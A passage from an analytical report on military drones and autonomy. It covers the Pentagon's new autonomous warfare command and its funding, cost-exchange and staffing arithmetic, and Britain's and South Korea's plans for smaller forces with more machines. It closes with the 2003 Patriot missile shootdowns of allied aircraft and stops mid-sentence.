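The services support the new command, at least in public. Their civilian heads appeared with Hegseth at an Army convention in October, and each service will set up its own component of the command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). Scanlon (2026) reported in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* that a memo of 1 October had already ordered the Army's vice chief of staff to establish a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command.

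### The $50 billion request

At the same convention, Hegseth said the Pentagon wanted roughly $50 billion to increase its stock of autonomous weapons from thousands to millions. The money would come through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets a simple majority in the Senate pass spending. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) treats this as separate from the $53.6 billion in the 2027 budget request. But Breaking Defense and Defense One both report that the $53.6 billion would also come through reconciliation, so the two figures may describe much the same money. The Pentagon has not explained how they relate, and adding them together could count the same money twice.

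The 2027 request at least has a breakdown, which Oliverio gives:

| Purpose | Billions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems | 16.9 | 32% |
| Defending against them | 14.4 | 27% |
| Supplying forces under attack | 13.5 | 25% |
| Software that lets machines work together | 4.5 | 8% |
| Institutions and personnel | 4.3 | 8% |

Less than a third of the money, $16.9 billion, is for buying uncrewed systems. That would buy a million drones only if they cost an average of $16,900 or less, and the average would have to be lower if the same money also paid for boats and large aircraft. At $100,000 each, it would buy 169,000 drones. Reaching "millions" therefore requires very cheap drones, several years of such budgets, or both.

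Congress may not provide even one year of funding. By September, Breaking Defense thought reconciliation was increasingly likely to fail, which would leave DAWG with the $1 billion in the ordinary budget request. That would be over four times its 2026 budget but less than 2% of the planned amount. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that the command's start-up money also depends on the reconciliation bill, whose passage was still in doubt in late October.

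Mitch McConnell, the Republican who chairs the Senate's defense appropriations panel, has voiced doubts about another reconciliation bill with defense money in it, MeriTalk reports. Tim Kaine, a Democrat, supports exploring the command but objects that funding it through reconciliation cuts out the minority party and the committees that normally decide spending. Other Democratic senators asked why the Pentagon needed more money when it had not yet committed all of the previous year's reconciliation funds, according to CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*.

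When a lawmaker asked how the Pentagon would pay for DAWG if the package stalled, Hegseth offered no backup plan (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon’s Big Bet on Reconciliation Sparks Lawmaker Concerns*). But Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told MeriTalk that the department would have to decide how much else to sacrifice for low-cost autonomous weapons. That decision would reveal more about the Pentagon's belief in drones than a request for extra money does, because the drones would replace things the services already want.

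### The cost exchange

The cost exchange compares what each side spends to destroy the other's equipment. Lieutenant General Steven Marks, who directs DAWG, told a conference in September that the United States is on the losing end of this exchange when an adversary can send a $100,000 drone against a $2 billion ship.

Those prices favour the attacker by 20,000 to one if every drone hits and one hit destroys the ship. If the defence stops a share *p* of the drones, the attacker needs 1/(1 − *p*) drones on average for each hit. If the defence stops 99%, that is 100 drones, which cost $10 million.

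The table uses Marks's two prices and adds a less severe case, in which a hit does $20 million of damage, or 1% of the ship's price. The $20 million is an assumption for illustration.

| Share of drones stopped | Drones per hit | Attacker's cost per hit | If the hit destroys the ship | If it does $20 million of damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | $200,000 | Attacker ahead 10,000 to 1 | Attacker ahead 100 to 1 |
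| 90% | 10 | $1 million | Attacker ahead 2,000 to 1 | Attacker ahead 20 to 1 |
| 99% | 100 | $10 million | Attacker ahead 200 to 1 | Attacker ahead 2 to 1 |
| 99.5% | 200 | $20 million | Attacker ahead 100 to 1 | Even |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | $100 million | Attacker ahead 20 to 1 | Defender ahead 5 to 1 |
| 99.995% | 20,000 | $2 billion | Even | Defender ahead 100 to 1 |

If a single hit can sink the ship, the conclusion reverses only when fewer than one drone in 20,000 gets through, which no crew should count on. If a typical hit requires only repairs, it reverses when fewer than one in 200 gets through. Marks did not say how much damage a $100,000 drone does to a large warship, and the argument depends heavily on that.

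The defender also has to pay for each interception. If stopping a drone costs more than the $100,000 the drone cost, the defender spends more than the attacker even if it stops every drone. If each interception costs $50,000, the break-even interception rate in the $20 million case rises from 99.5% to 99.75%. Cheaper interceptors can therefore help the defender as much as more accurate ones.

The calculation also leaves out factors that favour the defender. An attacker has to find a moving ship and bring the drone within range, which takes satellites, aircraft or other vessels. If this raised the full cost of each drone to $1 million, the break-even rate in the $20 million case would drop to 95%, excluding the cost of interceptors. Firing an expensive missile at a cheap drone can also be worthwhile, because it may save the ship and everyone aboard. The cost ratio between missile and drone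 matters more in a long war, when one side may run out of missiles or money.

Marks's example is also about American ships under attack. US attack drones would give China the same problem but would not protect the $2 billion vessel. The Navy still needs cheap defences, or ships it can afford to lose.

Even a ship that stops most drones is likely to let at least one through when many attack together. If the ship has a 90% chance of stopping each drone, the chance that at least one gets through is 65% with ten drones and 96% with 30. The real risk may be higher, because these figures assume that the defence works as well against the last drone as against the first, and a real crew may run short of missiles or time.

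Hegseth illustrated the point with Agincourt, where in 1415 a smaller English army with longbows beat French knights in expensive armour. Vincent points out that France went on to win the war. A side that loses to cheaper weapons can change its own equipment, so the Pentagon has reason to care about adapting quickly as well as buying cheaply.

### Lives at risk, and what an exercise can test

Uncrewed systems are also meant to reduce casualties. They do so at the point of contact, because nobody is aboard, but their operators may still be within the enemy's reach, as many Ukrainian drone pilots are.

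The effect on the risk of war is harder to predict. A president who loses a drone has no dead crew to avenge and can more easily decide not to retaliate. But the same president may send a drone where a crewed aircraft would have seemed too dangerous, and the other side may be more willing to shoot at it because no one is aboard. A war game could separate these effects by giving similar teams the same crisis, with a crewed aircraft in one version and a drone in the other. It would have to cover the decision to send the aircraft as well as the response to its loss, because a game that began after the loss would capture only the calming effect.

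TechRadar's *US Army is phasing out its futuristic drone and robot assault battalion* reports that Ukrainian troops in an exercise called Combined Resolve showed how drones can give a smaller, less well-equipped force an advantage. It also reports that Ukrainian drones disabled a US armoured brigade in simulated warfare so quickly that the brigade's equipment had to be brought back into play.

This is a serious warning about tanks that lack protection from drones, but a weak guide to the right mix of people and machines. The Ukrainians brought wartime experience as well as drones, and the result doesn't show how much each contributed. It also depends on the exercise's rules for what a simulated hit destroys. A better comparison would give two forces the same budget, let both defend themselves against drones, and have them take and hold ground. It would also count everyone needed to run the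 machines.

### Do uncrewed forces need fewer people?

That count can be surprisingly high. If one drone must stay over an area day and night, with a pilot and a sensor operator always at their screens, both seats must be filled for all 168 hours of the week. If each person works 40 hours, each seat needs 4.2 people, and the two together need at least nine. This excludes time for leave, training, repairing the aircraft and studying the video, as well as the spare aircraft and ground crews needed to replace the drone when it lands for fuel.

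With small expendable drones, by contrast, a pilot can fly one into a target and then launch the next, so a force that buys a million drones doesn't need a million pilots. The number of pilots needed depends on how many drones fly at once. In the robot assault at Lyptsi, the Ukrainian brigade used up to three people per drone. At that rate, 1,000 drones in the air together would need up to 3,000 people. Software that let one person direct ten drones would cut the number of pilots by 90%, but the number of mechanics and planners by much less.

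US special forces have concluded that they need dedicated robotics specialists. This October the Army inducted its first ten robotics technicians, warrant officers with the job code 390A. They program, build and repair robotic systems, fit them into combat operations and advise commanders on their use (Fletcher, 2026, *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare*). Army Special Operations Command had been working to create the job since 2024. Jerry Brown, a senior warrant officer in the special forces, said the work could not be "an additional hat" for a member of an existing team, who already has too much to master.

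The variety of drones adds to the training required. A special forces group in Alabama was using six to eight systems in one exercise, and Marks said that each required a different skill set. He wants one or two standard types. Standardising would reduce the need for trainers and spare parts, but it conflicts somewhat with the quick changes Hegseth wants from engineers, because a drone that changes every few weeks is hard to standardise.

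Hegseth is creating career paths in every service for what he calls autonomous warfighters, and the 2027 request includes $4.3 billion for institutions and personnel. He is not promising a smaller force. His choice of the longbow fits this plan, perhaps more than he intended, because an archer took years to train even though the bow itself was cheap.

### The battalion that went back to infantry

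In November 2025, six weeks before Hegseth's speech, the Army had taken the opposite approach. Its European command told an infantry battalion to find out how a dedicated drone unit could work and to learn from forces such as Ukraine's. TechRadar, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the battalion had about 600 soldiers. That number doesn't show how many people a drone unit needs, because the Army gave an existing battalion a new task instead of building a unit around the drones.

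In August 2026, less than a year into the experiment, an Army official said that the battalion would return to its airborne infantry mission after a large exercise in Germany. Sampson (2026) reports the decision in *US Army to end experimental drone battalion in Europe*, alongside a new strategy from General Christopher LaNeve, the acting chief of staff. LaNeve wrote that the Army must counter enemies who use uncrewed systems, but stressed "the fundamentals of Soldiering", including readiness and small-unit tactics. An Army spokesperson said that the battalion would refocus on its core tasks and that the Army remained committed to drones.

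Those reasons for valuing infantry skills don't explain what the experiment had found. The Army decided to end the battalion before it had the full results, which were due after the exercise. Personal rivalry may have played a part. General Randy George, LaNeve's predecessor, had set up the battalion, and CBS News' *U.S. Army moves to end drone battalion* (2026) describes tension between LaNeve and the senior officers who had envisioned it.

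Michael O'Hanlon, a defense analyst at the Brookings Institution, told the Wall Street Journal that Ukraine had "essentially revolutionized the close fight", that George was starting to understand this, and that any setback to his work would be dangerous. Even if O'Hanlon is right about Ukraine, closing the battalion may not set that work back, because an army can put drones in every infantry unit instead of concentrating them in special ones. LaNeve would have a stronger case if the Army had said where the battalion's drones and skills would go, but TechRadar notes that it had not.

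LaNeve's worry about basic skills has some support in Congress. The Senate's draft defense bill includes a proposal by Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton that would make the Pentagon assess how using AI affects essential fighting skills, according to the Arms Control Association. Soldiers who rely on drones to scout may become worse at scouting themselves, a skill they will need when an enemy jams the drones.

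The Army soon returned to dedicated units. Aviation Week's *Debrief* (2026) reports that by mid-October the Army had ordered the creation of autonomous units as well as the new command. Other parts of the military had never stopped creating such units. Central Command, which covers the Middle East, set up an attack-drone force in 2025 and announced a second, multinational one in the same month that the Army ended its battalion.

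### Objections to a separate command

The command's critics doubt that the United States needs another headquarters, though few deny that it needs drones. An analyst named Kavanagh, quoted by Common Dreams, called the Senate's version of the plan "the last thing the Pentagon needs" given its already massive budget. Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, warned that the command would create entrenched interests with a stake in preserving it.

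Grazier's objection applies to the Senate plan, which assumes that the services will eventually take over the work. By then the command would have a four-star general, a staff and contractors who depended on it. Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon’s New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026), written for those contractors, made the same prediction about the smaller headquarters planned in April but welcomed it because a permanent command would mean sustained demand.

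Critics also worry about oversight. Former defense officials told The Intercept that the plans were ripe for waste, fraud and abuse, and Turse (2026) argues in *Pete Hegseth’s Military of the Future* that Hegseth is inviting conflicts of interest. The risk of such conflicts is clearest in Project Meridian, a 120-day study of future warfare that Hegseth announced in the same speech. Its leaders include Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, a founder of Anduril, which sells the Altius attack drones and could profit if the study recommends more autonomous weapons.

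Replicator is the oversight critics' best evidence, because Congress had trouble finding out what that program bought. Marks says that all of DAWG's systems are classified. There are good reasons to hide a drone's range or software from China, but they apply less obviously to the number delivered and the total price. Congress needs those figures to tell whether the command is winning the cost exchange.

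## Britain and South Korea: planning for small armies with more machines

The Pentagon wants to add drones to a very large force, whereas Britain and South Korea are planning for armies that will stay small or keep shrinking. Britain chose its army's size and could pay for more soldiers by cutting other spending. South Korea has much less choice, because it depends on conscripts and has fewer young men every year.

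### What the 20-40-40 mix divides

Britain's plan comes from *The Strategic Defence Review 2025*, which the UK Ministry of Defence published in June 2025. Three outside reviewers led the work, and the government accepted all 62 recommendations. The reviewers thought the Army would probably need a "20-40-40" mix. Crewed platforms, such as tanks and helicopters, would make up 20% and control the rest. Another 40% would be reusable uncrewed platforms, such as drones that survive repeated missions. The last 40% would be "consumables", meaning shells, rockets, missiles and one-way attack drones.

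The review does not say what these are percentages of. They can hardly be shares of a count, because a single tank carries dozens of shells. General Sir Roly Walker, the head of the Army, was clearer later that month in *RUSI Land Warfare Conference 2025*, a speech to the London defence think tank RUSI. He said he wanted 20% of the Army's lethality to come from crewed platforms and 80% from the two other layers. By lethality he meant the ability to project destructive force, survive the enemy's attacks and keep going. He wanted to make each crewed platform five times more lethal, survivable and sustainable, not to cut the number of platforms to a fifth.

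Walker would spend half the money on the crewed 20% and half on the other 80%. He therefore expects a pound spent on drones and consumables to buy four times as much lethality as a pound spent on tanks and helicopters.

The mix's implications for tanks and helicopters depend on how much the Army's overall lethality increases. The table sets present lethality at 1 and uses Walker's assumption that nearly all of it comes from crewed platforms.

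| Total lethality | Crewed platforms (20%) | Drones and consumables (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (Walker's goal for 2030) | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 (the review's goal) | 2 | 8 |

If the Army became five times as lethal as it is now, the crewed platforms would contribute exactly what they do today. This fits Walker's remark about making each one five times more lethal, if the added lethality is attributed to the drones around it. At three times the present lethality, the crewed platforms would contribute less than they do now, so the Army could reach 20-40-40 by 2030 only if it let its tanks and helicopters dwindle. At ten times, the crewed platforms would have to double their contribution, and the other layers would have to add eight times the Army's total present lethality.

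### Ten times more lethal than what?

The reviewers measured their tenfold increase against a conventional armoured brigade, but did not explain how they arrived at ten. RUSI's *The Strategic Defence Review and the Challenge of Turning Ambition into Action* asked what the figure meant and how it related to the Army's existing goals for 2027 and 2030. When an MP asked what metric the government would use, the defence minister Maria Eagle (2025) did not name one, but pointed to classified simulations and to exercises in which the time from spotting a target to firing had fallen.

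The nearest thing to a public calculation is an example in Walker's speech. Two attack helicopters carry enough weapons for 16 kills at a range of 16 kilometres. Buying two more would raise that to 32. Walker said spending the same money on drones and one-way weapons instead would raise it to over 200, at a range of more than 50 kilometres.

These figures are "stowed kills", which count the weapons carried and assume that every one destroys a target. In practice, many drones miss or lose their link. But the drones add at least 184 possible kills and the extra helicopters add 16, so the drones would destroy more targets if more than about 9% of them hit, even if the helicopters never miss. Walker did not give a price, so the cost is harder to check. He called the idea a hypothesis and planned to test it with a prototype in a 2027 exercise.

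Reynolds and Watling (2026), in *Measuring Lethality*, a RUSI paper, define lethality as the rate at which a force inflicts damage relative to the rate at which it takes casualties. That is easy to work out after a battle and difficult to predict. They point out that the defence review called for a tenfold increase and also recommended finding out how to measure lethality. They propose four measures instead of one:

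- **Overmatch:** the share of British platforms that can threaten their intended targets.
- **Potential:** the most damage a unit could do, given its ammunition, accuracy, rate of fire and speed in finding targets.
- **Endurance:** how long a force can fight before it is exhausted.
- **Efficiency:** the damage done for the cost of each munition.

Walker's example covers part of potential and part of efficiency. It leaves out endurance, which has mattered greatly in Ukraine.

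The Army's best evidence so far concerns speed. Project ASGARD is a network that uses AI to connect sensors, headquarters and weapons. In *Chief of the General Staff*, a speech at the following year's conference, Walker (2026) said that ASGARD had cut a corps headquarters' planning cycle from 72 hours to one, and that a corps that used to attack 24 targets a day could now attack ten times as many, limited only by its munitions.

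That limit matters because 240 targets a day is a tenfold gain in lethality only if the corps has enough munitions to fire at them. The review promised up to 7,000 new long-range weapons, which would last 29 days at one per target. Shells and cheap drones would make the supply last longer, but some targets would need several shots. Reynolds and Watling argue more generally that efficiency can get more out of the weapons an army has but cannot make up for an absolute shortage.

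### People, money and drones by late 2026

The reviewers recommended an army of at least 100,000 soldiers, including 73,000 regulars, and did not use drones to justify a smaller one. They also saw a strong case for slightly more regulars when money allowed. In *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026), the ministry raised the figure for regulars to 76,000, which it hopes to reach between 2030 and 2035. In the year to March 2026, 980 more people joined the regular Army than left, although the House of Lords Library describes the longer trend across the armed forces as a decline.

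On paper, Britain's machines add to its personnel, and they also make up for soldiers it has never planned to recruit. The Army has promised NATO a corps headquarters and two divisions, and British planners assume that Russian troops would outnumber its forces. According to Reynolds and Watling, Walker has suggested that a British brigade should be able to defend itself against a whole Russian combined arms army, a far larger formation.

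The British government had promised the investment plan for autumn 2025 but published it on 30 June 2026, after military leaders and Treasury officials argued over the cost, according to AsiaOne's *Britain sets out a plan for future defence* (2026). Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) reports that the prime minister and two defence secretaries left office that summer, one of the secretaries before the plan came out.

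The plan provides over £5 billion for uncrewed systems across the three services over four years, about 2% of the £298 billion defence total. The land programmes listed in its table total £13.4 billion. Crewed vehicles, helicopters and close support artillery account for £9.2 billion of that, or 68%. New surveillance drones, armed drones to accompany Apache helicopters, and cheap expendable weapons account for £1.1 billion, or 8%.

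Walker's 50-50 split is still a long way off, though the table overstates the gap because it leaves out munitions. The plan includes £11.1 billion for the munitions and weapons of all three services, and the Army would need about £8 billion of that to reach an even split.

General Sir Richard Barrons, one of the three reviewers, said in Forces News' *Strategic Defence Review hailed as transformative* that the Army had the money for "about the first 20%" and might need another half a billion pounds a year to move faster. The investment plan includes £1.6 billion in new money for Army drones and ASGARD, or £400 million a year, which is fairly close to his figure.

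Some equipment has arrived. Walker said in his 2026 speech that the Army had spent £300 million on uncrewed and expendable systems in six months and that soldiers now had 10,000 small drones. British troops in Estonia use parts of ASGARD. In September the Army bought another 1,000 small drones for £16 million, or £16,000 each (Cawley, *British Army spends £16 million on 1,000 small drones*, 2026). In November the ministry announced £25 million for hundreds more drones and electronic warfare equipment (*Army buys hundreds more drones and electronic warfare kit*, 2026).

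These quantities are useful for training but small for a war. Polish analysts estimated that one Ukrainian brigade needed about 2,500 attack drones a month. If Britain's 10,000 were all attack drones, which they are not, they would last such a brigade about four months.

### Context-appropriate human involvement

Britain's standard for human control is older than the 20-40-40 mix. The policy paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can meet the standard by supervising the weapon live or by setting its operating limits before they release it. The ministry argued that live supervision could sometimes be a hindrance, because a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, for example, may have to open fire faster than a person can react.

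The standard therefore does not require a person in the loop, or even on the loop. Its requirements depend on the weapon and the setting, as they do under the similar American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment".

The UK Government has told the United Nations that it has no fully autonomous weapon systems, which it defines as weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement, or outside human responsibility and accountability. This definition makes the assurance nearly circular. A Harpy searching for radars is autonomous under the US definition, but it need not be "fully autonomous" under the British one, because the crew chose the area and the type of target.

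An earlier British definition was even narrower. In *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, Christian Enemark told a House of Lords committee that Britain had reserved the term "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction". He thought this would cover only weapons controlled by some highly sophisticated future AI, so Britain could promise not to develop autonomous weapons without giving up anything that existed.

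The committee largely shared that concern. *Proceed with Caution*, its report of December 2023, found that the government's approach had fallen short of "ambitious, safe and responsible". It urged ministers to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, including those that select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and to ensure human control throughout a weapon's life. The committee argued that without a definition Britain could not make meaningful policy on these weapons or take a full part in international discussions.

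The government refused in February 2024, replying that existing law already prohibits the conduct that worried the committee. It also feared that others would treat an official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning some of these weapons, and thought such a treaty would harm British defence.

The first argument has some merit, because an unlawful attack is unlawful whatever the weapon is called. But Parliament cannot learn from the law which weapons Britain has. When a minister says that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons, nobody outside the ministry can check the claim without knowing how much human involvement counts as appropriate. Members of the UK Stop Killer Robots campaign made a similar complaint when the policy appeared, in Article 36's *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*. They welcomed the policy's recognition that there is a line machines should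 not cross, but found little detail about where it lies.

The ministry has since issued internal rules that set out some of the procedure. *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) applies to AI throughout defence, from office software to weapons. It requires project teams to assess ethical risks over the whole life of a system, and each major part of the ministry to have a senior officer responsible for AI. Under the rules, a system's dependability depends on its context, including the mission, the surroundings, the system's limits and the part people play, so a drone that is dependable over open sea may not be dependable over a village.

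This is a sensible way to run projects, but it leaves the central judgment to the people running them. The terms also vary. The Cove, an Australian Army website, notes that the rules refer to "appropriate human oversight", while the wider British policy refers to meaningful human control achieved through context-appropriate involvement.

The government may loosen its approach. In February 2026 the ministry began reviewing the safety and operating regulations for uncrewed and autonomous systems (techUK's *Call for evidence*, 2026). Al Carns, then armed forces minister, later suggested that exceptional circumstances might require removing people from targeting decisions, according to Gadget Review's *UK Military Looks At Allowing Lethal Strikes With Zero Human Intervention*. The investment plan envisages some weapons that will not need human approval for each strike, according to the aviation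 website MiGFlug (*The UK's Drones Won't Always Ask Permission to Fire*, 2026).

If MiGFlug is right, this would still be a smaller change than it sounds, because the 2022 policy already allowed people to exercise control by setting limits in advance. The difference would be how often the forces use that permission. A ship's defences may need it for a few seconds, while armed drones flying with Apaches might need it for a whole mission. The plan's chapter on land forces does not specify who would approve the drones' strikes.

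The human role in headquarters is already changing. Walker described ASGARD as the foundation of a headquarters "where humans increasingly get to say yes or no". At 240 targets a day, staff in a corps working around the clock would have to approve or reject a target every six minutes on average.

### South Korea's missing conscripts

South Korea had about 690,000 troops in the early 2000s, according to Siow in the South China Morning Post. By July 2025 it had 450,000, down from 563,000 in 2019. The main cause is that fewer men are reaching enlistment age, in a country with the lowest birth rate in the world (Reuters' *South Korea's military has shrunk by 20% in six years*, 2025). The number of 20-year-old men fell by 30% between 2019 and 2025, to 230,000.

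The government had planned part of the reduction. The *2018 Defense White Paper* set a target of 500,000 troops by 2022, including about 365,000 in the Army. The Ministry of National Defense expected technology, officers and civilian staff to do more of the work. The military has lost 113,000 troops since 2019, 50,000 more than the 63,000 planned. During the restructuring, it disbanded or merged 17 divisions and other large units, many of them in the two provinces along the northern border, according to Militarnyi's *South Korea's Army Shrunk by More Than 100,000 Troops in Six Years*.

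The decline will continue for at least two decades, because the future conscripts have already been born. Multiplying the number of men who turn 20 each year by the length of service gives a rough estimate of how many conscripts an army can have at one time. Most South Korean conscripts serve 18 months, so 230,000 men a year can supply at most 345,000 conscripts. South Korea recorded about 272,000 births in 2020, about 140,000 of them boys. When they turn 20 in 2040, a yearly intake of that size can supply at most 210,000 conscripts. Both figures are too high, since some men are unfit or exempt, but the difference of 135,000 is a fair guide to the size of the decline.

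Machines do not fully solve this problem, because the military still needs people to operate them. KION, an American broadcaster, reported the defence ministry's warning that further decline could bring "limits in operating equipment". Defence minister Ahn Gyu-back wants around 50,000 technical personnel who can run advanced weapons and later move into civilian careers, according to The Korea Times' *Defense minister pushes military overhaul to address troop shortage* (2026). He has proposed salaries of about 40 million won a year for staff sergeants, which puts the military in competition with civilian employers for a shrinking group of young people.

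The government also plans to train 500,000 drone operators (Herald Business' *Defense Security Command overhaul, service academy merger under review*). That is more than the whole active force, so the target makes sense only if conscripts learn to fly drones as a basic skill and carry that skill into the reserves. Seoul has moved in the opposite direction from Washington on organisation. Asharq Al-Awsat's *SKorea Says to Train 500,000 'Drone Warriors' to Counter NKorea* reports that it dismantled its drone operations command and plans to replace it with a body for policy and support, leaving operations to individual units.

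### Cameras in place of border guards

The clearest plan to replace soldiers with machines is for South Korea's border with North Korea. The defence ministry intends to cut the troops at guard posts near the Demilitarized Zone, the strip that separates the two countries, from 22,000 to 6,000 by 2040. Stars and Stripes (2026) reports that AI-enabled surveillance systems would replace many of the soldiers removed.

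This would cut the guard by 73%, but the 16,000 soldiers freed would equal only about 12% of the 135,000 conscripts that South Korea stands to lose by 2040. Other parts of Ahn's plan would save soldiers by giving their work to other people. Contractors would guard more of the bases in the rear, and the Coast Guard would take over watching the coast.

South Korea's border with the North, about 250 kilometres long, suits cameras because it does not move and almost nobody is allowed there. Thermal cameras can watch an empty hillside all night without tiring, while soldiers get bored and miss things. Even with only 6,000 guards, there would be 24 per kilometre, though many would be off duty at any one time. Some Ukrainian units have held their front with one or two soldiers per kilometre.

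A guard who sees a figure in the dark can call out, go closer, take a prisoner or shoot. A camera can only watch, and with fewer soldiers nearby, help will often take longer to arrive. One way to allow a faster response is to add a gun to the camera system.

### The SGR-A1: who fires?

In 2006 the South Korean company Samsung Techwin unveiled the SGR-A1, a fixed sentry gun with daylight and infrared cameras, software that detects people, and a machine gun. It could challenge an intruder through a loudspeaker, request a password and recognise raised arms as surrender. South Korea's military tested it at the border in 2010.

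Accounts conflict on whether a human must decide when the gun fires. In 2007 a Samsung engineer told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that a human should make the final decision, but the magazine reported that the gun also had an automatic mode in which it could fire without a human decision. In 2010 a company spokesman said that it could not fire automatically at what it detected. The design may have changed, or one source may have been describing what the gun could do and the other how the army meant to use it. There is the same confusion about the Altius and Kargu drones.

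The case for an automatic mode seems strongest in the DMZ because people have so few innocent reasons to be there, but some of those who cross are defectors. In August 2024 a North Korean soldier defected by walking across the eastern end of the border. On a thermal camera, a defector looks much like an infiltrator. He may not know the password, and he can't raise his arms if he is carrying a wounded friend. A soldier at a screen may misjudge him too, but can wait, ask a superior or send a patrol. A mistaken shot could also start a fight between the two armies.

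Keeping that soldier at the screen reduces the saving in personnel. One operator can watch several guns while nothing happens, but an attack at many points would bring many requests to fire at once. The army would then have to add operators, accept delays, or let the guns fire unless someone stopped them. As in Ukraine, a shortage of people creates pressure for more autonomy, even if the government bought the machines only to reduce the number of guards.

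South Korea has made general commitments to human control of military AI. The Blueprint for Action, a non-binding document from a summit it hosted in 2024, says that people remain responsible for military AI and calls for appropriate human involvement, including judgment and control over the use of force. It does not require a soldier to approve each shot. South Korea's main AI law, in force since January 2026, exempts systems used only for defence. The border plan is for surveillance, so for now soldiers still decide whether to fire. Both the law and the blueprint would allow a later government to arm the cameras.

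### If the machines come late

If the new machines arrive late, Britain would have roughly as many soldiers as it has now, but it has promised NATO the fighting power of a much larger force. The Army has also given Ukraine many of its older tanks, guns and shells. It will start retiring its Wildcat reconnaissance helicopters in 2027, before their replacements are in place. It is doing so partly because it expects up to 24 new surveillance drones by 2029. If the drones are late, the Army would have less reconnaissance capacity for longer. Britain could keep the Wildcats flying or recruit more soldiers, but either would cost money.

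South Korea could keep its guards at the border if the cameras were late, since the cut is spread over 14 years, but it would have to find the 16,000 soldiers elsewhere in a shrinking force. By 2040, each extra month of conscription would provide at most about 12,000 troops, so keeping the guards would require every conscript to serve roughly six more weeks. That would be unpopular but feasible. Longer service would not make up the whole loss of 135,000 troops, because each conscript would have to serve almost an extra year.

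## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003: people supervising an automatic weapon

US Patriot crews in the Iraq war of 2003 had much the same job as a South Korean border guard would have if South Korea armed its border cameras and let them fire unless the guard intervened. Patriot is a ground-based air defence system whose radar tracks objects in the sky, whose software classifies them, and whose interceptors can destroy aircraft and ballistic missiles. In March and April 2003 Patriot batteries stopped Iraqi missiles, but they also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

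Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, with an operator in the loop, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s and later investigated the shootdowns. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he criticises the automatic mode as nearly all-or-nothing because it gives operators few chances to influence an engagement.

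### The Tornado

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry. At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, the Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait and had just begun to descend from about 18,000 feet. A Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles.

1. The battery's radar picked up the Tornado and began to track it.
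2. The software compared the flight path with its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The path matched.
3. The battery sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft answers automatically. It got no reply.
4. The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. They had about a minute to decide whether to engage.
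5. They launched an interceptor, which killed both airmen instantly.

The inquiry board wrote that the crew launched the interceptor. This wording suggests a deliberate decision, but the board did not specify the system's operating mode. The military news story *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators found the crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense".

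Each sign that the Tornado was a threat had an innocent explanation. The software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, and the board thought they should have been based on those Iraq had. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery had also not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.

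The crew could not easily check with anyone else. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice with false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

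A person made a decision here, but almost everything the crew knew came from the system they were supposed to check. The software already used the lack of an IFF reply as one of its criteria, so a crew that took the missing reply as confirmation would have counted the same evidence twice.

### The F/A-18

Hawley writes that after the Tornado's loss, batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. The change was meant to give commanders a second look.

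On 2 April two F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier from central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) says military investigators found that one Patriot battery reported an incoming missile to a command centre, which also classified the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery reported a missile and concluded that it was itself the target. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the track was a missile.

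Hawley writes that the supposed missile was a false track caused by electromagnetic interference. Ding (2024) explains in *Machine Failing* that Patriot radars could produce such "ghost tracks" when they operated close together and followed the same aircraft. If that happened here, the second report did little to confirm the first, because the same interference could have caused both.

Accounts differ on whether anyone ordered a launch. According to the Post, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley writes that the officer in charge only wanted to prepare, and ordered "Bring your launchers to ready". But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 instead. The interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

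In the Post's version, people deliberately ordered an attack because they had false information. In Hawley's, nobody intended to fire yet, and the officer either did not know or forgot what the order would do. An extra approval step would help much more with the second problem than the first.

The investigation also found that soldiers had violated launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, but Central Command took no disciplinary action. An Army board had recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and that the board was judging with hindsight.

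### How much warning a crew gets

Patriot has an automatic mode because a ballistic missile can arrive before a person has time to check it. The time left for a decision is:

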